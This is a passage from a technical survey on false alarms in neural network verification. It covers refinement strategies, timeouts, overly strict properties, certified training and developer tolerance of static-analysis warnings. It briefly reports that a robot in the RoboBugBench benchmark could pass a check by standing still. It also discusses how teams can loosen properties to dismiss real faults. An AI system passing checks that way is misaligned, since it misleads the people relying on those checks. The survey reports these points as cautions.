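A few hard problems account for most of the fall from 1,699 branches to 8, since the median for BaBSR on that network was only one branch. The reduction saved less than three seconds per problem on average. On CIFAR-10 Wide, the new rule usually did slightly better than BaBSR, but a few very large searches made its average worse. FSB had the lowest mean time on three of the four networks. The counterexample is a useful guide, but these results don't justify replacing FSB everywhere.

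### Choosing which case to examine next

A tool also has to choose which unsolved case to take from the queue next. The basic loop takes cases in order of arrival. Zhang and colleagues instead start with the case that seems most likely to contain a real violation. They score each case by how many splits produced it and how negative its bound is. A case produced by many splits has less overapproximation, so a negative bound is more likely to reflect a real violation.

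They tested two versions on 690 robustness problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. One always takes the most suspicious case, and the other sometimes chooses at random early in the search. The first version had a median speed-up of 2.2 times and a maximum of 81 times over their own basic branch and bound, which used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing ReLUs. It solved 539 problems, while basic branch and bound solved 276 and α,β-CROWN solved 307. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less informative because all the tools reportedly ran on an eight-core CPU, and α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs.

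The speed-up came from problems with real violations, where the search can stop at the first one. On properties that held, the new search order took about as long as the old one, because a proof has to cover every case regardless of order. The new order therefore does little to help clear false alarms.

Ren and colleagues' method can also speed up proofs. Along any path of successive splits, the bound usually rises until the checker can prove the case. Their tool fixes several ReLUs at once, then searches for the point where the proof first succeeds, instead of computing a bound after each split. On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, it reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% compared with two existing tools, and by up to 44.7% on one network.

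### Trying cheap checkers first

A cascade runs a fast checker on every input and passes only the unresolved ones to slower checkers. Maleki and Adibi's two-checker experiments, described earlier, used this method and saved 42% and 82% of the semidefinite checker's average time on their two networks.

Suppose three checkers take T₁, T₂ and T₃ minutes per input. If the first proves a share p₁ of the inputs and the first two together prove p₂, the average time is

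T₁ + (1 − p₁)T₂ + (1 − p₂)T₃

This assumes that the difficult inputs take no longer than average. The first checker saves time overall only if T₁ is less than p₁T₂, the time it saves at the second stage.

Maleki and Adibi also built a cascade from three versions of the semidefinite checker, adding constraints at each stage. On the first network, the loosest version proved 42% of the images and took 104 minutes per image. The middle version proved 88% in 152 minutes, and the full version proved the same 88% in 329 minutes. The formula gives an average of about 231 minutes for running all three in sequence, which matches the time they report.

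The first stage of this cascade takes more time than it saves: it takes 104 minutes per image and saves about 64, which is 42% of the middle version's 152 minutes. Skipping it reduces the average to about 192 minutes, the same as the reported time for a faster variant. Running the middle version alone would take 152 minutes, but nobody could know beforehand that the full version would prove no more images. A small pilot sample can help decide which stages to keep.

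With the much faster linear checker run first, the shortened sequence averaged 111 minutes on the first network and 35 on the second, which is 66% and 89.5% less time than running the full semidefinite checker on every image.

### When to tighten, split or stop

Tightening the bounds is usually the best first step because it creates no new cases. In the two-ReLU example, optimising the slopes clears the alarm for a limit of 0.8 but not for 0.6. If the bound stops improving before it meets the limit, the checker has to split the problem into cases or use a tighter kind of relaxation. Shmuel and Katz describe tools that tighten the bounds after each split to keep the number of cases down.

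Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five, so halving every range once gives 32 boxes. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the same step would give about 10²³⁶ boxes. Input splitting also reduces the errors that arise because interval arithmetic does not account for values that depend on the same inputs, and it works with activation functions that have no kink to split at.

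For images, splitting neurons usually works better than splitting inputs. Splitting a ReLU removes its relaxation error completely, while halving the range of a single pixel may change very little. *Closing the Loop* (2026) combines the two methods, describing each case by both a subset of the inputs and a list of ReLUs whose signs are fixed.

The decision to stop should depend on whether the analysis is still making progress. Yang and colleagues took the 15 images that their tool had failed to prove within five rounds on the smallest network in the table. Raising the limit to 20 rounds proved two of them, and raising it to 50 proved no more. In the remaining regions, no ReLU changed state after the ninth round, so the later rounds had almost no chance of success.

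Switching to a different tool may help more than giving the same one extra time. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 111 problems that the basic loop did not, and the basic loop solved 80 that α,β-CROWN did not. It is reasonable to record the result as "unknown" if the bounds have stopped improving, a second tool has also failed, and stronger attacks find no counterexample.

### What a timeout allows the user to claim

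After a timeout, the user cannot say whether the network satisfies the property. Whether a check times out depends on the hardware and settings, so a faster machine might have settled the question.

An unfinished search can still support weaker claims. Suppose CROWN runs out of time after splitting the two-ReLU example at x = 0. It has still proved that y never exceeds 0.6 when x is at most 0, and that y never exceeds 1 for any permitted x. If the deployed system can reject positive values of x, the first claim may be all the user needs.

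With input splits, the volume of the open cases also limits how many inputs can be violations. Here half of the permitted range is still open, so at most half of the inputs can violate the property if every x is equally likely. Yang and colleagues calculate this limit for ACAS Xu networks. After they divided the inputs into 32 parts, their refinement at least halved the limit given by DeepPoly in more than 90% of tests. Such a limit offers little protection against an attacker, who can choose the rare inputs that fail.

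The share of cases a tool has proved can differ greatly from the share of permitted inputs those cases cover. For example, it may have proved 99 of 100 cases while the last one covers most of the inputs. The volume of inputs in a case is especially hard to calculate after neuron splits, because each case contains the inputs that produce a particular pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. A user can still check whether a given input belongs to a proved case by running the network and comparing its ReLU pattern with the case's.

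A record of an "unknown" result should include the unresolved cases and their bounds, as well as the tool version, time limit and failed attacks. Someone with a better checker can then work on those cases without repeating the whole search.

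## Deciding whether the property asks for the right thing

Refinement can clear an alarm only if the real network satisfies the property as written. A network can violate a property and still behave harmlessly if the property is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose an engineer limits the output of the two-ReLU network to 0.4, although the machine it controls can tolerate 0.6. The violation at x = 0.5 is then real, so splitting or tightening won't remove it, even though the machine can tolerate the output.

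Once a run of the real network has confirmed a violation, someone who knows the application has to decide whether the output would be an error and whether the input could ever occur.

### Counterexamples that an expert would excuse

For a handwritten 0 that looks a little like a 6, α,β-CROWN found a slightly altered version that a network reads as a 6. A person could reasonably read it as a 6 too, but the new label still violates local robustness. An expert-rejected counterexample is a concrete counterexample like this one, which breaks the written property but which a domain expert would not call an error.

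Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how common these false positives are. They gave each image a set of acceptable labels and excused a counterexample if the network's label for it was in that set. They ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 images from each dataset. Experts could not realistically label thousands of counterexamples, so they used other classifiers instead, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label normally counted as acceptable if at least three of the nine, or four of the thirteen, predicted it.

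| Network | Radius | Counterexamples | Excused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.03 | 695 | 48 | 6.9% |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.05 | 881 | 49 | 5.6% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.03 | 340 | 30 | 8.8% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.05 | 584 | 33 | 5.7% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.03 | 313 | 16 | 5.1% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.05 | 507 | 14 | 2.8% |
| **All MNIST** | | **3,320** | **190** | **5.7%** |
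| CIFAR-10, base | 0.03 | 615 | 12 | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 0.03 | 691 | 18 | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.03 | 925 | 45 | 4.9% |
| **All CIFAR-10** | | **2,231** | **75** | **3.4%** |

The paper's headline rates, 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, match only the first row for each dataset. The pooled rates are 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

On each MNIST network, the larger radius produced many more counterexamples but almost the same number of excused ones. The excused cases probably come mostly from digits that were already ambiguous, where a small change is enough to alter the classification.

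Afzal and colleagues then checked the classifiers' decisions by eye for the first row of each dataset. On MNIST, 13 of the 48 counterexamples that the classifiers had excused were real errors, and 44 of the 647 that they had counted as real were excusable. That makes 79 excusable counterexamples out of 695, or 11.4%. The paper's figure of 12.86% is probably a slip, because its share of real errors, 88.63%, leaves 11.37%. On CIFAR-10, 35 of 615 counterexamples were excusable, or 5.7%.

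People therefore excused more counterexamples than the classifiers did, but they still judged roughly nine in ten to be real errors. On these networks, an overly strict property explains only a small part of the violations that α,β-CROWN reports.

### Allowing more than one correct answer

If an image could reasonably be a 1 or a 7, the property can allow both. Afzal and colleagues let the classifiers vote on the original image x, which gives a set of permitted labels E(x). The relaxed property requires the network to choose a label from E(x) everywhere within the radius. The checker searches that region for an altered image on which some label outside E(x) scores at least as high as every label inside it. For example, suppose E(x) contains "1" and "7", and the network labels x as "1". If the network's scores on an altered image are 2.0 for "1", 2.4 for "7" and 1.1 for "8", that image violates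 the strict property but not the relaxed one.

They reran the two-layer MNIST network at a radius of 0.03 and again judged the counterexamples by eye.

| | Strict property | Relaxed property |
|---|---|---|
| Images proved robust | 294 | 307 |
| Counterexamples | 695 | 682 |
| Judged excusable | 79 (11.4%) | 22 (3.2%) |
| Judged real errors | 616 | 660 |
| Timeouts | 4 | 4 |

The checker found 44 more real errors with the relaxed property, even though that property forbids less, because it stops at the first counterexample it finds. Under the strict property, it may stop at an image that the network classifies as a 7, an error an expert would excuse. Under the relaxed property, it has to keep searching and may then find a nearby image that the network classifies as an 8.

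The stand-in classifiers may make the same mistakes as the network under test. In the first experiment, they excused 13 real errors on MNIST, 27% of everything they excused in that row, and 4 of 12 on CIFAR-10. Three of the nine MNIST classifiers, like the MNIST networks under test, had no training against attacks. Networks trained in similar ways often fail on the same altered images, and three votes were enough to excuse a label.

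Voting on the original image removes part of this risk, because an attack can't influence the vote. But the classifiers can still make the same mistake about an unusual original. If three classifiers misread an oddly written 4 as a 9, the relaxed property permits "9" throughout the region, even if every person would see a 4.

### Points that may not match any sentence

A property can also be too strict because its pre-condition covers inputs that never occur. The safeNLP benchmark, in which α,β-CROWN found violations in 647 of 1,080 instances, is an example. Its two small networks are meant to act as filters for chatbots, one recognising users who ask whether they are talking to a machine and the other recognising medical questions.

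Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the designers' account of how they built each test. The designers take one sentence and generate variants of it by adding typing errors, changing words and paraphrasing. A language model turns each version into an embedding, here a list of 30 numbers that is supposed to place sentences of similar meaning close together. The designers then draw the smallest box that contains all these points, and the network must assign the same class to every point in the box.

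The box already overapproximates the rewordings before the checker relaxes any ReLU. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and three rewordings landed at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The smallest upright box around them also contains (0, 2) and (2, 0), which are far from all three. In 30 dimensions a box has over a billion corners, and a handful of sentences may determine its size.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call the resulting mismatch the embedding gap in *NLP Verification*, the study behind the benchmark. Many points are not the embedding of any sentence, and the study reports that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. Nobody can convert a point back into a sentence either, so a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that a person can't read. It is a concrete counterexample for the small network, but the 647 violations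 don't measure how many sentences a user could type to fool the filter. The benchmark was still part of the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues.

Shrinking the region makes proofs easier but can leave almost no sentences inside it. Casadio and colleagues measured this by generating new rewordings and counting how many fell inside the regions. In their tests on medical questions, they used an approximate checker called ERAN.

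| Region around each sentence | Regions proved | New rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, each number within 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, each number within 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around paraphrases | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The tiny cubes were nearly always provable, but they contained only 10 of 11,209 new rewordings. The larger cubes and the boxes contained about the same share of rewordings, yet ERAN proved ten times as many of the boxes. Many of the failures on the cubes must therefore depend on where the region extends rather than how many rewordings it contains. Some were false alarms from ERAN's relaxation, but the complete checker Marabou also proved more of the boxes (62%) than of the larger cubes (38%). The new rewordings came from the same original sentences as the regions, so the regions may contain fewer of the questions that real users ask.

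A better-fitting shape can remove alarms without excluding any of the rewordings. Casadio and colleagues rotate the axes to follow the data before drawing a box. In the two-number example, this would reduce the box to the line through the three points. For one network, they also tried zonotopes instead of rotated boxes, and the share of regions that the checker CORA proved rose from 29.10% to 55.73%.

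The rewordings can be wrong. A language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. A box that includes this point requires the network to misclassify it, so an alarm there could mean that the network is right. Two annotators judged that 20% and 24%, respectively, of a sample of such paraphrases had changed class. Across all types of rewording, they often disagreed about which ones had changed.

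The same mistake can undermine a proof, because a verified box may contain sentences from the wrong class. Casadio and colleagues found such sentences in at most 3 of 3,400 boxes, but only about 22% of those boxes were verified, so the rate among verified boxes was closer to 0.4%.

Developers can't turn a counterexample back into a sentence, but they can generate many more rewordings, embed them, and look for any that fall inside the box and get the wrong class. A person can read such a sentence and decide whether the error matters. If the search finds nothing, the alarm is unresolved, because another wording might still fall in the faulty part of the box.

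### Ranking violations by severity

A yes-or-no property treats every forbidden output alike. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, propose that the analyst sort outputs into levels before checking, from fully safe through tolerable to unsafe. The checker then reports the strictest level it can prove.

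Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that reads road signs. For a slightly altered image, the checker bounds the score for "stop" between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. The ranges overlap, so either sign could win. If the score for "50 mph" lies between −1 and 0.5, that sign can't win, because its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score for "stop". The checker can't determine which sign the network will report, but it has then proved that the sign will be one that calls for caution. They call this result "abstract safe". It needs no further refinement, so a graded property can give a useful answer where a strict one would leave an alarm.

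They tested the idea with α,β-CROWN on 50 CIFAR-10 cases at each of two radii, with a limit of 100 seconds per case. The middle level allows confusion within groups such as mammals or land vehicles, and the loosest distinguishes only animals from vehicles.

| Radius | What the network must get right | Safe | Abstract safe | Unsafe | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Exact class | 46 | – | 4 | 0 |
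| 1/255 | Group | 46 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/255 | Animal or vehicle | 46 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/255 | Exact class | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
| 2/255 | Group | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 2/255 | Animal or vehicle | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

At the larger radius, the loosest level reduced unsafe results from 11 to 1 and timeouts from 12 to 4. The number of fully safe cases stayed at 27, so the network was no more accurate than before, but the results give more information about how bad its errors can be.

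A second test used a simulated robot that follows a person without colliding. When the person walked towards it, the robot was supposed to back away quickly. With a bright patch or slight noise in the camera image, it failed this requirement but stayed within looser speed limits that the analysts considered tolerable. With a simulated sensor failure, it broke both the requirement and the looser limits. A yes-or-no property would have marked all three cases as equally unsafe, but the graded one showed which fault to fix first.

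The result depends on how the analyst chooses the groups, and Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is subjective. Their CIFAR-10 hierarchy counts a horse as both a mammal and a land vehicle, so it tolerates confusing a horse with a truck. The road-sign group also treats errors in both directions alike. Reading "yield" as "stop" causes a short delay, but reading "stop" as "yield" could send the robot into traffic unless it has a fallback such as slowing down for both. Casadio and colleagues similarly point out that mistaking a 20 mph sign for a 60 mph sign is more dangerous than the reverse. A safer property would permit errors only in the harmless direction.

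### Guarding against convenient changes

The main objection to all these methods is that a team can use them to dismiss real faults. Permitting more outputs or covering fewer inputs can turn a violation into a proof, but never the reverse. A team that loosens its property after each alarm will therefore get better results whether or not the network is safe.

A property that is too loose is also harder to notice than one that is too strict, because it produces a clean result rather than alarms that someone investigates. Research on software testing gives some indirect support for this worry. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models helped decide whether a program had behaved correctly. Of these, 38 mention checks too weak to detect faults, and 11 mention checks that rejected correct behaviour. These counts don't show how often each problem happens.

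Some properties are wrong and should be changed. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatic repair of robot software, shows how to test a change for both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances. Its automatic grader at first wrongly rejected 43.8% of acceptable cases, which the researchers traced to a defect in the grader. After recalibrating it, they compared its decisions with independently assigned labels. It wrongly rejected one of six acceptable cases and wrongly accepted two of eight unacceptable ones, and the rate of wrongful acceptance was no higher than before. The samples are tiny, but counting only the rejections would not have shown whether the grader had just become more lenient. The researchers also found that a robot could pass one of their checks by standing still.

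A team that verifies neural networks can take similar precautions:

1. Write down the property, the tolerable outputs and the reasons for them before running the checker.
2. Ask someone who did not build the network to judge the counterexamples, without knowing which verdict the team hopes for.
3. Keep a collection of known real faults and check it against every revised property. If a revision excuses one of them, it is too broad.
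4. Record each change with its date, its reason, the counterexample that prompted it and the name of the person who approved it.
5. Try the revised property on new inputs, since the team chose the revision to fit the old ones.
6. Publish the results under both the old and new versions.

For the two-layer MNIST network, the last step would mean reporting 294 proofs under the strict property and 307 under the relaxed one. Readers could then inspect the images that account for the difference and decide whether the extra labels were reasonable.

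## Training the network so that the checker can prove it safe

Developers who can't clear an alarm by refining the analysis or correcting the property can change the network instead. Programmers sometimes rewrite ordinary code by hand to suit an analysis tool, but a neural network can be retrained automatically. Certified training minimises a quantity that includes the checker's bounds, which favours networks that the checker can prove safe.

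### A loss that includes the checker's bound

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. For a classifier, let zⱼ be the correct class's lead over wrong class j. The usual loss is

L(z) = ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(−zⱼ))

which is close to zero when every lead is large. Certified training also uses bⱼ, the smallest lead that interval arithmetic allows anywhere in the permitted region. The basic method minimises

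κ·L(z) + (1 − κ)·L(b)

The first term measures ordinary error and the second measures the computed worst case. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) set κ to ½ when they tested this method in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*. Suppose there are two classes, the correct one leads by 2 on the original image, and the interval bound allows the lead to fall to −3. The two losses are 0.13 and 3.05, so the combined loss is 1.59, nearly all of it from the worst-case term.

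The true worst case lies somewhere between what an attack finds and what the intervals allow. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes newer losses that combine the two. If a is the lead on the attacked image, one of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − w)·L(a) + w·L(b)

With a = 1 and w = 0.1, this loss is 0.59. A similar method, CC-IBP, mixes the two leads before computing the loss, which gives L(0.6) = 0.44. Both methods become training on attacked images when w = 0 and pure interval training when w = 1. A very small w can be enough. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used w = 0.01 when each pixel value could change by 2/255 of its full range, and w = 0.5 when it could change by 8/255.

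### Why training against a loose bound tightens it

The computed worst case is the true worst case plus a surplus. Both depend on the weights, so training can lower the loss by reducing either one.

Suppose an input affects the output along two paths, one multiplying it by 3 and the other by −2. Raising the input by 1 raises the output by 1, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for the cancellation and allows a change of up to 5. A network with a single path that multiplies by 1 responds in the same way, but interval arithmetic gives a change of only 1, so a loss based on intervals favours this second network.

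The same thing can happen with ReLUs. Interval arithmetic raised a false alarm on the two-ReLU network from earlier, y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), when the limit was 0.6. Between −1 and 1, the following network computes exactly the same function:

y = ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x) − ReLU(x − 0.5))

The inner ReLUs are never negative and the formula only subtracts them, so interval arithmetic now gives an upper bound of exactly 0.5. The alarm disappears although no output has changed. Real training usually changes the function too, but this kind of rearrangement lowers its loss.

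Koller and colleagues measured the computed output sets of MNIST networks. The average size was 276 for a network trained with TRADES, a method that uses adversarial images but no bounds, and 4.8 for one trained with interval bounds. Overapproximation may not explain all of this difference, since the networks' true output ranges may differ too.

Training with tighter bounds does not always produce better networks. De Palma notes that the loosest bounds have often worked best, because the resulting loss changes more smoothly as the weights change. Published results are mixed. CROWN-IBP, which adds linear bounds to intervals, gave lower verified accuracy than plain intervals on CIFAR-10 but higher on two harder datasets.

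### The price in ordinary accuracy

De Palma tried to recover some of the accuracy that certified training loses. The method, CC-Dist, first trains a "teacher" network on attacked images. It then trains a "student" with CC-IBP and an extra penalty that keeps the student's last hidden layer close to the teacher's.

Each cell below gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, then the percentage both classified correctly and proved robust (verified accuracy). TinyImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet64 has 1,000.

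| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet64, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only (teacher) | 88.2 / 1.2 | 78.2 / 0.0 | 47.2 / 17.4 | 40.3 / 0.0 |
| Intervals | 68.1 / 56.2 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 16.0 / 6.1 |
| SABR (intervals on a small box around the attack) | 79.9 / 63.3 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 38.7 / 25.9 | 20.3 / 12.4 |
| SortNet (limited rate of change) | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 | 14.8 / 9.5 |
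| CC-IBP | 79.5 / 63.5 | 54.5 / 35.4 | 41.3 / 26.5 | 25.9 / 13.7 |
| CC-Dist (student) | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 | 28.2 / 14.0 |

The student classifies fewer images correctly than its teacher in every column, by about 7 and 23 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 3 on TinyImageNet and 12 on ImageNet64. The CIFAR-10 losses are down from about 20 and 29 points with plain interval training. The full loss is probably larger than these figures suggest, because training on attacked images usually lowers ordinary accuracy too.

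The teachers' verified accuracies come from only the first 500 test images, which can be unrepresentative. On ImageNet64, the student's verified accuracy was 5.6% on those images and 14.0% on the full set. De Palma also tuned the settings on the same images used for the final results, which is common in the field but may make the figures slightly too high.

### Limiting the rate of change

A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L·d. Suppose the correct class scores 2 higher than the runner-up, and its lead over any other class shrinks by at most 4 per unit of distance the input moves. Then moving the input by less than 0.5 can't change the label, and proving this doesn't require intervals.

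Finding the smallest valid Lipschitz bound L is hard, so tools usually overestimate it, and this can cause false alarms too. For Euclidean distance, they can multiply the spectral norms of the layers, where a layer's spectral norm is the most that its weights can stretch a vector. In the original two-ReLU network, the norms are √2 and √5, which gives L ≈ 3.2. The smallest valid L is 1, because the output never changes faster than the input.

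Lipschitz regularisation trains the network with a penalty for outputs that change rapidly as the input changes. Other designs build the network from layers that can't increase the distance between inputs. SortNet, the strongest of these designs in De Palma's comparison, had the highest verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, almost 5 points above the student, with nearly the same ordinary accuracy. In the other three columns, it scored much lower than the student on both measures.

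### Reducing the number of undecided ReLUs

Developers can also train the network to have fewer unstable ReLUs. The IBP-R method adds a penalty of u·|l| for each ReLU whose input ranges from a negative l to a positive u. This penalty is twice the area of the triangle relaxation, and it is zero for any ReLU whose input cannot change sign. Lowering it tightens the relaxation and can leave branch and bound with fewer ReLUs to split. In the figures De Palma collects, IBP-R reached a verified accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, close to SABR's, but less than 28% at 8/255.

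A low penalty doesn't guarantee a tight interval bound. The original two-ReLU network has a total penalty of 1.75 and the rewritten one has 2.25, yet interval arithmetic proves only the rewritten network safe.

A network that suits one checker may therefore be difficult for another. Koller and colleagues also estimated Lipschitz constants for their MNIST networks. The interval-trained network had far smaller computed output sets than the TRADES network, but its estimated Lipschitz constant was nearly 300 million times as large. The estimates are presumably very loose, but the TRADES network would have been easier to verify with a checker that relied on them.

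### Comparing training methods on one architecture

The 2025 verification competition included a benchmark based on this comparison. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the CORA team trained one architecture, with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They used ordinary, interval and set-based training on each dataset. They set a short time limit to encourage fast verification.

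α,β-CROWN proved 22 of the 180 instances, found violations in 131 and left 27 undecided. The published results list instances by number without naming the network, so they don't show which training method made verification easiest.

These figures limit how much the special training can have helped. If the instances were divided equally, 60 concerned ordinarily trained networks. Even if all 60 were violations, at least 71 of the other 120 must have been violations too. Most properties of the specially trained networks would then have been false, and no improvement in the checker could have proved them.

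Koller and colleagues report separate results for interval and set-based training, but none for ordinary training. Set-based training encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope and penalises the size of that set. Interval training computes a single gradient from the worst case, while set-based training gives each possible output its own gradient, pointing towards the centre of the set.

A six-layer convolutional network was trained and checked with a single zonotope pass, without branch and bound. Each table cell gives the percentage of images classified correctly, the percentage still classified correctly under a PGD attack, and the percentage proved robust.

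| Training method | MNIST, 0.1 | SVHN, 0.01 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.4 / 98.4 / 0 | 91.3 / 78.3 / 0 | 83.0 / 67.4 / 0 |
| Intervals | 97.8 / 96.3 / 95.6 | 72.3 / 61.3 / 46.9 | 46.5 / 42.1 / 36.8 |
| SABR | 97.9 / 95.8 / 92.8 | 81.8 / 63.3 / 12.6 | 54.2 / 48.0 / 40.0 |
| Set-based | 98.8 / 97.5 / 95.9 | 82.7 / 72.4 / 39.6 | 63.9 / 55.2 / 37.8 |

On MNIST, set-based training lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point compared with TRADES and raised the share of inputs the checker could prove safe from 0% to 95.9%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 19 points and the checker proved only 37.8% of inputs safe. On TinyImageNet, the checker proved only 0.02% safe.

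Putting more weight on the size of the output set helps only up to a point. In a separate MNIST test, raising that weight from 0 to 0.1 increased the share proved safe from 89.4% to 94.0% but reduced ordinary accuracy from 98.9% to 97.6%. Raising it further to 0.3 lowered both.

The checker also affects these results. SABR's verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 40% here and 63% in De Palma's comparison, which used a different network and a branch-and-bound checker with up to 600 seconds per image. The single pass is much faster and takes about 30 minutes for all 10,000 MNIST test images.

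### Whether the change serves safety or the checker

A network that is easier to verify isn't necessarily safer. In both the Relusplitter benchmark and the two-ReLU example, rewriting a network changes how hard it is to verify but not its outputs. A developer who chooses networks by verified accuracy alone may therefore reject a better one.

The SVHN results show how this could happen. The single zonotope pass proved the interval-trained network safe on 46.9% of images and the SABR network safe on 12.6%, so a developer using that checker would choose the interval-trained network. But the SABR network's accuracy on unperturbed images was 9.5 percentage points higher, and it withstood the attack about as often.

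A better checker sometimes makes retraining unnecessary, so it is sensible to try one first. Chiu and colleagues explain that tight verification against Euclidean changes had been limited to Lipschitz-regularised networks. On five networks without this regularisation, their method raised verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over earlier methods, or by 27 to 63.5 points with branch and bound. One of the five was CNN-small ADV, the MNIST network on which nearly all of α-CROWN's alarms were false. A developer who replaced that network because of the alarms would have been reacting mostly to the checker's weakness.

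The case for certified training is that attacks can't prove a network robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's teacher resisted AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on 73.3% of images, but the verifier proved it robust on only 1.2%. Its true robustness could be anywhere between those figures. The student's true robustness is between 64.6% and 70.7%, so it could be slightly less robust than its teacher or far more robust.

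The student's remaining alarms are also more informative. By the earlier formula, at most 17% of them are false, compared with at most 73% of the teacher's. At 8/255, the limits are 2% and 42%.

Whether these benefits justify the lost accuracy depends partly on the share of images, q, that an attacker changes. Suppose the attacker changes them in the worst permitted way, and an attacked image counts as correct only if the checker proved it safe. The student then gives more correct answers than the teacher if q is above about 10% at 2/255, or about 39% at 8/255. If the teacher is as robust as it appears under attack, it gives more correct answers than the student at any q.

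This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A developer who must rule out one dangerous error may reasonably accept many harmless ones in exchange for a proof. At 8/255, SortNet's proved accuracy of 40.4% is close to the 41.6% on which the teacher resisted attack, so choosing the teacher would add at most about one point of robustness, but 23 points of ordinary accuracy.

The loss of accuracy matters least when a network's only purpose is to support a proof, because it has no other task to perform less well. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a way to train and verify such a network at the same time. The network represents a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones.

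## How developers respond to tools that raise too many false alarms

The strongest evidence on how people react to false alarms comes from studies of static analysis tools, which look for faults in ordinary program code without running it. None of the studies below involved people using a neural network verifier, so the results apply to neural networks only by analogy.

Most of these tools are also unsound, unlike the checkers in earlier sections. They look for patterns that often indicate a bug, and they miss many bugs. Their false alarms therefore come from imperfect patterns as well as overapproximation. But a person who receives a warning from either kind of tool has to decide whether to spend time on a report that may be wrong.

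### What developers say they will tolerate

Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). Sixteen worked at one large company and four were graduate students with industry experience. Most also ran a tool during the interview and explained what they were doing. All 20 thought static analysis was worthwhile, but 14 complained about the tools' output, including false positives and long lists of warnings with no clear structure. One described his reaction as "ehhh forget this" because the warnings were so arduous to sift through.

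Even more, 19 of the 20, complained that they couldn't understand the results. Some thought false positives would be less of a burden if the tools presented their output better. Interviews on this scale can show why people dislike a tool but not how common each reason is. Johnson and colleagues also spoke only to people who had already used such a tool.

Christakis and Bird (2016) ran a larger survey for *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*. They invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers, and 375 replied. The survey included a question about the highest false positive rate developers would accept.

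| False positive rate | Developers who would accept it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 24% |

Christakis and Bird recommend that tool designers aim for a false-alarm rate no higher than 15–20%. But more than half of their respondents would already object at 15%, which suggests a stricter target. These are stated preferences, though, and developers rarely know a tool's true rate because they would have to investigate every warning to find out.

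The developers ranked false positives third among their complaints, after irrelevant default checks and badly worded messages. Only 9% of respondents had stopped using program analysis altogether. They stopped mainly because their team no longer required it, they had moved to a team that didn't use it, or they couldn't find a suitable tool. False positives may still have influenced the teams' decisions, but few individuals seem to have stopped because of them.

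The survey also points to two likely problems for neural network verifiers. About three quarters of the developers would wait no more than a few minutes for results, but a single robustness check can take 1,000 seconds. Some also objected to tools whose results vary between runs, for example because of timeouts. The results of a verifier with a time limit and a randomised attack can easily vary in this way. If an alarm disappears on the second run, the developer can't tell whether a change to the network removed it or the computer was less busy.

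### Correct warnings that developers treat as false

Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action after seeing it, whether or not the warning was correct (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*).

An incorrect warning can count as a success if it leads a developer to improve the code. In a book chapter on its tools, Google describes a Java check that flags the method "contains" on a table of keys and values. The method searches the values, but programmers often mean to search the keys. A programmer who did mean to search the values has no bug to fix, but may still switch to the equivalent method "containsValue" because it is clearer.

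Developers may also take a correct warning for a false alarm if they misunderstand it. Another Google check flagged calls that passed too many values to a function for formatting text. About once a week, someone reported that the check was wrong because the text had as many placeholders as values. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only the placeholder %s and the programmers had used others. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain this, although the analysis had not changed.

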